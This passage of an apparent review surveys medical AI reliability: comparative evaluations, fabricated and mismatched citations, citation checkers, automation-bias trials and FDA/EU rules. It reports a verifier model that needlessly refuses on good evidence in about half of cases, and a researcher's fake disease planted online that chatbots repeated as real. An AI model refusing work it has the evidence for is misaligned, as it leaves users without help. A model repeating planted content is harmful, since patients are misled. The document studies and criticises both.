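The same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. They then asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. For each system they calculated

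win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons.

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Many comparisons were ties, so OpenEvidence had a clear lead over Claude even though physicians rated it more accurate in only 38.1% of direct comparisons between the two.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for it. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without one also preferred its answers. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was for the quality of its sources, yet that figure comes from physicians who saw the answers without their citations. Length also mattered, since every system had a positive score for accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its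 comparisons.

Each team took its real questions from people who already used one type of product, which may have favoured that type. But Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin. OpenEvidence had trailed far behind on HealthBench in the New York test, so the source of the questions cannot explain the whole reversal. The scoring method probably explains much of it. HealthBench awards points for items on a written list, while Feng's physicians compared two answers directly. The products had also changed in the months between the tests.

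NOHARM used another method, counting harmful recommendations and omissions. None of the three studies measured how often the cited papers supported the claims, though such support is a large part of what a search tool offers. For now, doctors can reasonably choose by task. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher who had no part in the New York study, told Spichak that he chooses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

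### A faithful answer can be false

Even a system that completes every step correctly depends on the quality of its documents. An answer is faithful if its sources support it, and true if it matches the facts. The model that cited an eye study for a vaccine's efficacy gave a roughly true figure that the study did not support. A model can also report its source accurately and still give a wrong answer because the source is wrong.

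Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, demonstrated this by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She mentioned the condition in blogs and posted preprints about it, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Their supposed author, whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section stated that the paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

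ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all presented bixonimania as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Smithsonian magazine reports that in 2025 ChatGPT might have suggested it as a possible cause to a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström found that chatbots began with conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

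According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the preprints also misled three researchers in India, who cited them in a paper that the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and later retracted. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots.

In her account, she does not report how often chatbots repeated the invention, or whether they learned it in training or found it through search. She expected the false pages to enter models' training text through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but a chatbot with search could also have found them directly. In either case, a user who followed a citation to one of the preprints would have found a real document that supported the chatbot's claim. The user would have discovered the problem only by judging the document itself or looking for independent evidence of the disease.

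Commercial pages are a more ordinary source of misleading information. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a November study in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments to consumers, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to governments and other public bodies.

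| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. They suspect that these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches.

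Many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions, so even a chatbot that summarised their pages accurately could mislead a parent. However, the figures measure links rather than false claims, and a clinic's page can be accurate. The range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that developers have considerable control over which sources their chatbots use.

### Declining when the evidence is missing

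When a search finds nothing adequate, a system can report this, which is called abstention. Ning and colleagues built MedTrust-RAG around a verifier, a model that checks the 32 highest-ranked documents before the system answers. If the documents contain enough evidence, the verifier writes out the reasoning with a citation for every statement, and another model answers from that reasoning. Otherwise, the verifier flags the evidence as insufficient and lists what is missing. The software adds the missing points to the query and searches again, with a limit of three rounds.

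If the last round also fails to find support, however, MedTrust-RAG answers from memory, so the user gets an unsupported answer. Answering anyway makes sense for the multiple-choice tests the researchers used, because a blank earns no points. In a clinical product, a developer could replace that final step with a refusal.

MedTrust-RAG improved accuracy somewhat, averaging 64.1% across three benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and 72.6% with Qwen3 8B, 2.7 and 2.4 points above the best alternative. Ordinary retrieval had improved on the same models' reasoning without documents by only 1.1 and 0.5 points. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not show what a current system could achieve.

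The verifier's main fault was refusing too often. Ning and colleagues trained it on more than 17,000 examples, including bad examples in which a model refused despite having good evidence. By their automatic measure, this reduced needless refusals on the MedMCQA entrance-exam questions from 63.3% to 49.1%, which is still very high. Saglain's test shows the same trade-off. After the single poor search, the models recognised most claims labelled "not enough information" but judged far fewer of the others correctly than they had from memory.

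A needless refusal matters little to a doctor with another reference at hand, but it could delay an urgent call by the daughter. A refusal is more useful if it includes what the search failed to find and advice to ring a pharmacist or the prescriber now.

### Looking up drug interactions in a database

Searching papers is a poor way to check a list of medicines for interactions. Researchers seldom publish a paper to report that two drugs do not interact, so a search that finds nothing may mean that the pair is safe or that nobody has studied it. Curated databases such as Lexicomp instead contain their editors' conclusions about interactions.

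To use a drug-interaction database, a program converts each medicine to its standard ingredients, so that Bactrim becomes trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. It then quickly looks up every pair of medicines on the list. The model explains the results and relates them to the patient. The lookup gives the same result every time, unlike GPT-5 in the surgical cases.

In the intensive-care study, if GPT-5 had reported exactly the pairs that UpToDate grades D or X, it would have avoided 646 of its 726 warnings and caught the 25 grade D interactions it missed. But UpToDate was also the answer key, so a perfect score would be automatic and would not show that patients were safer.

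Neither Kudaş nor Normand and colleagues allowed such a lookup when testing interaction advice. The closest evidence comes from MedCalc and DoseBench, where models did better when given the formulas or dose limits, though GPT-5.6-terra did not approve fewer prohibited doses.

Supplying the right rule therefore helps, but a model may still misapply it. For the most serious interactions, a developer can have the program display every grade X warning, whatever the model writes. To measure the benefit for patients, researchers could give a model the same drug lists with and without a database and have pharmacists grade the advice independently of that database.

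Some errors would remain. A program that doesn't recognise Monomil XL will check the wrong ingredients or none, and databases differ in which interactions they classify as serious. The lookup also covers only the medicines on the list, so the model would still have to ask the daughter what her mother takes for her knees.

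## Checking citations automatically

Even when a search finds the right documents, a model can cite the wrong one for a sentence. Developers can catch some of these errors by running another program on the finished answer, and journals can run the same kind of program on manuscripts.

### What a checker does

Suppose a chatbot tells the daughter that trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole raises the INR and that nitrofurantoin usually has little effect on it, citing one paper for each antibiotic. A full check takes seven steps.

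1. Split the answer into claims. The sentence contains two, one about each antibiotic. This step catches no bad citations, but it shows which claims have no citation at all.
2. Match each claim to its reference. A program that tested each paper against the whole sentence might wrongly reject both.
3. Confirm that the publication exists by searching for its title in indexes such as PubMed. This catches fabricated citations. Looking up only the PMID would miss most of them, because a guessed PMID usually leads to a real record.
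4. Compare the authors, journal, year and identifiers with the record. This catches real papers with wrong details, such as the fat-tissue study with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.
5. Fetch the abstract or, if possible, the full text.
6. Judge whether the text supports the claim. This catches wrong-paper citations. The judge is usually a language model.
7. Correct the reference, remove it or flag it.

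The way the program handles a failed reference can make an answer worse. If it deletes the reference but keeps the sentence, the reader cannot tell that the claim failed a check. If it asks the model for a replacement, the new reference has to go through the same checks.

*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that does most of this for peer reviewers and leaves the final decision to them. The tool also accounts for cautious wording, so "may raise the INR" needs weaker evidence than "raises the INR". Checking a typical manuscript with about 39 references took 11 minutes, mostly to fetch the papers. A chatbot's reply has fewer references, but users expect it within seconds, so a developer may be tempted to check only that the papers exist.

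### Dead links and mismatched PMIDs

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how well such an existence check works on web links. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as stale, since the page had once existed.

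Ten commercial models and research agents each hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their links. Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, hallucinated 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so the difference may come from how each company built its product. On a separate set of expert questions, medicine was among the worst fields. There, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead (either hallucinated or stale), as were 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

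The researchers then gave these three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions from all fields.

| Model | Dead links before correction | Dead links after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. On the full set of questions, where the researchers classified links by a different method, GPT-5.1's starting rate was 8.5% and Claude's was 9.4%. The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the corrected answers contain the same proportion of unclassified links, the dead ones among them would add one or two percentage points to the final rates, which would still be low.

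GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, benefited much less. It called the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

Rao and colleagues did not test whether the new links supported the claims. A model can pass a link check by replacing a dead link with any working one.

Recent evidence suggests that mismatched PMIDs are now a larger problem than dead links. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises an August preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three newer models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and the share that were faulty was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabricated papers, while 77% were valid PMIDs that belonged to a completely different article.

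Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic checker, based on a language model, on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty references, and its specificity was 98.6%, or about three false alarms among the 208 sound ones. This is an excellent result, but the task was mostly easy, because a program can detect that a PMID belongs to another article by comparing two titles, without judging any medical evidence.

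### The *Lancet* audit of published papers

In May 2026, Topaz and another group of colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that looked for nonexistent references in about 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with a PMID, a program retrieved the record and compared it with the printed reference. It filtered out harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, then searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of these databases, and as an ordinary error if the title existed under another identifier.

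The program classified 4,046 of the 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so about 3,700 of these were probably fabricated and 360 were false alarms. The share of papers affected rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

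The audit's counts of fabricated references are probably too low. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed ID. Publishers often add these IDs by looking references up in PubMed, and an invented paper should fail that lookup, so fabrications may be more common in the excluded group. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabrications that the program caught. The audit also did not count real papers cited for claims they do not support.

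The audit cannot show how many of the fabrications came from AI. The main evidence that AI played a large part is timing. Retraction Watch reports that the sharpest rise came in mid-2024. The researchers argue that papers written with chatbots would have started to appear then, because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. But that delay alone would put the first such papers in mid-2023, so the argument also depends on authors having taken up chatbots gradually.

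If AI were the only thing that had changed since 2023, it would account for about 90% of the affected papers in early 2026 (1 − 277/2,828). But the researchers say that paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have become more active, and that changes in the collection's journal coverage may have contributed. They found 11 papers by the same two authors in a single surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills may well use language models too, in which case both fraud and AI would have caused the same fabricated references.

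Finding fabricated references has so far led to few corrections. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

### Does the paper support the claim?

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that automates the harder judgement. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to decide whether the sources support them. The team, which is not the one behind NOHARM, tested seven models on 800 questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

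Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. These figures are historical, since newer generations have replaced all these models.

In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the team's account of an earlier version, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower energies. A check for matching topics would have passed this citation. The questions came from Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate articles and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The model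 did worst on the Reddit questions, which resemble the daughter's, with only 30% of its answers fully supported.

In that earlier version, GPT-4 was the judge, and it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours GPT-4 because a consensus is less erratic than one doctor's opinion. The standard was also lenient. A statement counted as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the model being tested had cited a different source for that statement.

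Using a leading model to check every statement in millions of answers is expensive. In March 2026, a team led from the US National Library of Medicine presented *Med-V1*, a much smaller model for this task, with three billion parameters (Jin, Fang et al., 2026). The team first had GPT-4o-mini write two claims about each of a million PubMed abstracts, one that the abstract supported and one that it contradicted. A search engine paired these claims with related papers, and three language models voted on how well each paper supported its claim, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). The team then trained Med-V1 on 1.5 million of the resulting scores.

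The team then tested Med-V1 on 14,274 claims, each paired with an article and to be labeled "support", "contradict" or "not enough information". The two versions of Med-V1 averaged 72.8% and 73.2%, about the same as GPT-5 and other large models. The small models the team started from scored about 51%. When two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors, they found that 139 were defensible verdicts or involved badly written claims, so the test probably understates how well these models judge claims.

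### Seven ways to ask for a citation

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions. They asked the models for references in five standard citation styles, and also as a bare PMID or DOI. They tried to match each reference to a record with a PubMed tool, then used Med-V1 to judge whether the matched abstract supported the claim, counting scores of +1 and +2 as support.

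| Requested format | References matched to a PubMed record | Matched but unsupported, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver style | 61.4–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% (all five styles) | 44.9–53.0% (all five styles) |
| APA or MLA style | 44.6–50.4% | as above | as above |
| PMID only | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DOI only | a minority | over 80% | 47.5% |

The PMID row fits what Ahmed and colleagues found with rare diseases. A developer who wants references from a model's memory should therefore ask for titles and authors and use a program to look up the PMIDs.

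GPT-5's rates of unsupported claims in the standard styles were no lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5 also made more claims per answer (18.6 to 36.3, compared with 5.1 to 7.4), so a reader would see more unsupported ones.

The rates themselves are much less reliable than the differences between formats. Med-V1 also examined 57,000 citations in expert-written clinical guidelines and found support for only 54.2% of them. By the criterion used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, the other 45.8% would count as hallucinations, about the same as the models' rates in the standard styles. The guidelines' true rate is probably lower, because Med-V1 was given only titles and abstracts, and many of the cited papers probably contain the evidence in their main text. The same limitation must account for part of the two models' rates.

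### How many bad citations get through?

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 citations, 160 of them bad, which is close to the wrong-paper rate in OpenBioRQ. A checker with 85% sensitivity would flag 136 of the bad citations. If its specificity is 90%, it would also flag 84 of the 840 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Good citations | 84 | 756 | 840 |
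| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 citations that pass the check, 24 are bad, or about 3%, compared with 16% before the check. If errors are independent, the chance that a list of ten references contains at least one bad one falls from about 83% to 27%. However, 38% of the flags are wrong, so a program that deletes every flagged citation also removes a tenth of the good ones.

The 24 that remain will probably be mostly papers on the right topic, which are also the hardest for readers to spot.

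When bad citations are rare, false alarms become the main problem, as they did with drug interactions. If only 15 of the 1,000 citations were bad, the same checker would flag about 13 of them along with 98 good ones, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct. A checker with 90% specificity would have raised nearly ten million false alarms on the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit. The audit's filters kept false alarms to a few hundred, but may also have screened out real fabrications.

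Med-V1's results on guidelines show the same difficulty. It flagged about 2,700 of 57,000 citations, or 5%, as contradicting the statement they were attached to. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. Seventeen of the confirmed contradictions concerned whether a treatment works. In one, a guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. About two-thirds of the reviewed flags were wrong, so deleting flagged citations automatically would do more harm than good. The flags are still valuable as a shortlist for a human reader, because nobody is likely to check all 57,000 citations.

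### Paywalls, abstracts and disagreeing judges

To check whether a paper supports a claim, a program needs the paper's text. Mocan and colleagues tried to fetch the full text of 992 references and succeeded with 86% of those in computer science but only 35% of those in biomedicine. Across all fields, more than half of the papers they couldn't get had no free copy anywhere. A checker without journal subscriptions therefore has to rely on the abstract for most medical references, and the abstract may leave out a side effect or a result for one group of patients.

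Full texts create another difficulty because the program has to find the relevant passage. *Ref Verifier*, using GPT-5.6-terra, located the evidence in 98% of abstracts but in only 68% of full papers. The same model judged about 72% of a set of biomedical citations correctly when given the right passages, and about 62% when given passages the tool had picked. This may be why full papers hardly changed the wrong-paper rate in Jeong's small comparison.

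Judges also disagree about what counts as support. When Mocan and colleagues treated "partially supported" as support, *Ref Verifier*'s accuracy on the biomedical citations was 72%. When they treated it as "not enough information", accuracy on the same verdicts fell to 32%. Nearly half the citations in OpenBioRQ fell into this middle category, so a small change in the definition of support could greatly alter a published error rate.

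People find these cases hard too. Three annotators with biomedical training graded 100 of Med-V1's training examples on the five-point scale, then discussed their differences and agreed on a grade for each. Individually, they had chosen the agreed grade for 54, 57 and 69 of the examples. The three language models matched it on 62, 70 and 73, and their combined vote matched it on 74, only one more than the best single model. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make, and models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

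Researchers can show this uncertainty by reporting results from two judges made by different companies, as Jeong did. A product could similarly show the reader the passage it relied on instead of only a tick.

### Claims that carry no citation

A checker that starts from the references never examines claims that have no citation. If a chatbot tells a woman to halve her mother's warfarin dose and cites no source for that advice, every citation in the reply can pass while the most dangerous sentence goes unchecked.

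Uncited claims are common even in careful medical writing. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divided 50 reference texts on tumours, which it treats as model guidelines, into 5,133 claims and found that only 43% had a citation. A missing citation is not an error in itself, since a writer does not need to cite a study for a definition.

But leaving out uncited claims can inflate a score. The benchmark's measure of factual consistency skips claims with no link and requires only that the cited page be about the same specific topic, so the defibrillator citation would probably have passed. Baichuan-M3-Plus, a Chinese medical model, scored 97% on this measure while reproducing 28% of the claims in the expert texts. A model could also raise its score by citing only its safest statements.

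The alternative is to check every claim, cited or not. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* does this by splitting an answer into individual facts, each of which a program can trace to a source and correct if necessary. For an uncited claim, the checker has to find the evidence itself, and it may fail, as most of the searches in Saglain's test did. A developer could limit the extra work to the claims that matter most, such as doses and instructions to stop a medicine.

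A source may support a claim and still be a poor one. A citation to one of the bixonimania preprints, for example, could pass all seven steps. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Adequacy depends on the study's design, its age and the patients it covered. A program can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but deciding whether a small trial in younger patients should guide treatment for a 68-year-old with poor kidney function requires clinical judgement.

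## Expert review and its limits

Clinicians can supply that judgement at three stages. Experts can test a system before its release, a doctor or pharmacist can check each answer before acting on it, and auditors can examine samples of answers that people have already received.

Reviewers have the most time when they test a model before release. They can look up every claim and find recurring faults, such as confusing brand names or advising patients before asking them anything. But they can try only the questions they think of, and the developer may later change the model.

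A clinician who checks each answer knows the patient and can stop bad advice before it does harm. Only this kind of review protects that patient, but it usually gives the reviewer the least time.

Audits cover questions as real users word them and can show whether a product is getting worse. But they come too late to protect the patients in the sample, and small samples often miss rare errors. If a severe error occurs in one answer in 1,000, an audit of 200 answers has an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). An auditor reading the reply to the daughter also would not know what her mother takes for her knees.

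### Why omissions are hard to see

Reviewers can catch false statements more easily than omissions. If a model wrongly describes nitrofurantoin as suitable for patients with poor kidney function, a doctor can look up the claim and find the error. But if the answer omits kidney function, every sentence in it may still be true. The doctor will notice the gap only by working out independently what a complete answer would contain, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

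Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive." Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which are also the errors reviewers are least able to catch. NOHARM's graders could find them because they worked from a list of necessary actions that specialists had approved in advance. A doctor could do something similar by noting the essential points before reading the model's answer, though this would take extra time.

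*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who asks a model about two common drugs as a first check. The model finds no major interaction. That may be right for most patients but wrong for one with poor kidney function, and the doctor may then skip the interaction database. In another invented case, a model wrongly lists a discontinued medicine as current in a discharge summary. A rushed junior doctor skims the summary, misses the error and signs it, and the patient ends up back in hospital.

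### Doctors with GPT-5.4 at hand

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how much a model helps doctors with NOHARM's cases. They recruited 101 US physicians, about half of them from academic medical centres and nearly all from internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- With conventional resources, they could use internet searches and standard references but no AI.
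- With AI assistance, they had a chat window connected to GPT-5.4.
- With any resource, they could use whatever they liked, including chatbots and clinical AI products.

Every doctor worked under every condition, a crossover design that removes much of the effect of individual skill. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them. The doctors produced 606 plans, which the model judge marked against the same lists of actions it had used for the AI systems.

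The score combined precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that specialists considered appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Actions were weighted by the harm that getting them wrong could do, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions with weights of 24, 24, 8 and 1, or 57 in total. A doctor who recommends one severe-weight action, the moderate one and nothing harmful has a precision of 100% and a recall of 32/57, for a score of 72%. Adding the other severe-weight action would raise the score to 99%, so a single serious omission can outweigh several small improvements.

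The doctors' plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had found the same shortfall with an older model.

Many doctors made little use of the assistant, GPT-5.4. Doctors sent it at least one message in 222 of the 404 cases where they could use AI, and averaged only 1.8 messages in those 222. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. Doctors who used AI did considerably better than those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors who used it may also have been more skilled or had easier cases.

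The chat transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added every suggestion, their plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice. The combined plans could outscore the model's advice only because the doctors had also thought of good actions that the model had missed.

The scoring may exaggerate how far the doctors fell short. Language models proposed the actions on the answer key, so the key may lack some that only a doctor would think of. The judge was strict about implied actions, which may also have lowered the doctors' scores, because doctors often write tersely. Some doctors may have rejected a suggestion for a good reason. These objections matter less to a comparison of the same doctors with and without AI, so the evidence that assistance helped is stronger than the evidence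 that doctors are worse than models.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The NOHARM trial used a model's ordinary advice, most of which was sound, so it provides little evidence about whether doctors notice when a model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this by planting errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

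The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o and ordinary references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's unaltered advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

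| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the entire drop came from the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

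Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole gap to automation bias, but their design cannot establish that. In three cases, doctors in the error group received bad advice where the other group received good advice. Without a third group working with no AI, we can't tell how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on help. Real models also err in far fewer than half of cases, so doctors using them may stop checking after reading 50 sound answers, whereas doctors in the study may have become suspicious of the rest after spotting one planted error.

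The same group later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

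So the true benefit could be anything from trivial to large, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights are probably more useful, because a benchmark average doesn't show which answer is wrong. They may work less well outside the trial, because other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors that models commonly share. A green light on a shared error could also make a doctor trust the wrong answer more.

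Explaining the AI's reasoning does not always help either. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes an earlier trial of AI that reads medical images. Clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when the AI was systematically biased, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and coauthors warned that time pressure would probably compound such errors. The result may not apply to language models, because a written argument with references gives a doctor more to check than an explanation of an image reading does.

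### Pharmacists checking a model's work

Pharmacists are the natural reviewers of advice on drug interactions, but the comparisons described earlier tested them against models, not working with them. In its test, Katana AI reviewed surgical patients' charts much faster than pharmacists did. A hospital using it would have to decide how much of each review a pharmacist should check. A pharmacist who repeats the whole review saves no time. One who reads only Katana's warnings, about three per patient, can quickly reject the few inaccurate ones but will probably not discover an interaction that Katana missed.

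In the NHS test, the clinician could see gpt-oss-120b's output when judging every patient, so the test does not show what human review added. To find out, researchers could remove real interactions from a model's reviews and insert false ones, then compare what pharmacists catch using those reviews with what other pharmacists find from the charts alone.

### Models reviewing models

A second model can check an answer in seconds and without fatigue. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on NOHARM's cases, using leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In self-review, a model revised its own advice. In a chain, another model revised the first model's advice. In an ensemble, several models answered separately and one combined their answers.

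Some teams of models outperformed the best single model, but only when a strong model did the final review. Combining models without regard to their strength or order could make the advice worse. With the same final reviewer and team size, teams that combined models from different developers scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, but the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different developers make partly different errors. Suppose two models each omit a necessary action in 10% of cases, and the second reviews the first's advice and adds any omission it notices. The final advice will lack the action in 1% of cases if the omissions are unrelated, but in 10% if both models always omit it in the same cases. A gain of 2.6 points suggests that the models still miss many of the same things, although a reviewer that deletes good advice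 would also reduce the gain.

The experiment graded only the advice. A second model's ability to detect that a citation leads to the wrong paper depends on whether it retrieves and reads the paper, as the automatic citation checkers do.

### What regulators ask of the reviewer

US law makes the possibility of human review a condition for leaving some medical software unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) explains the condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance of January 2026. The guidance itself is not binding, but it interprets a law that Congress passed in 2016. Under that law, software is not a medical device, and so escapes the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria:

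1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

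To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. Users should be able to identify, obtain and understand its sources, such as a guideline with its date.

The FDA also considers automation bias, where a professional may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Both risks grow under time pressure, so software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined which decisions count as time-critical. The warfarin question is hard to classify because waiting several days could be dangerous,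 but taking ten minutes to read a source would not be.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify as unregulated include programs that identify drug interactions from current product labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A database lookup fits this description well, but a model answering from memory does not, because neither the doctor nor the developer can tell which sources a particular warning came from.

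The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, has no equivalent exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. If a manufacturer intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 places it at least in class IIa, and an independent body must assess it before sale. Software whose errors could cause serious harm or death falls into a higher class. As in the United States, how the software is regulated depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer declares.

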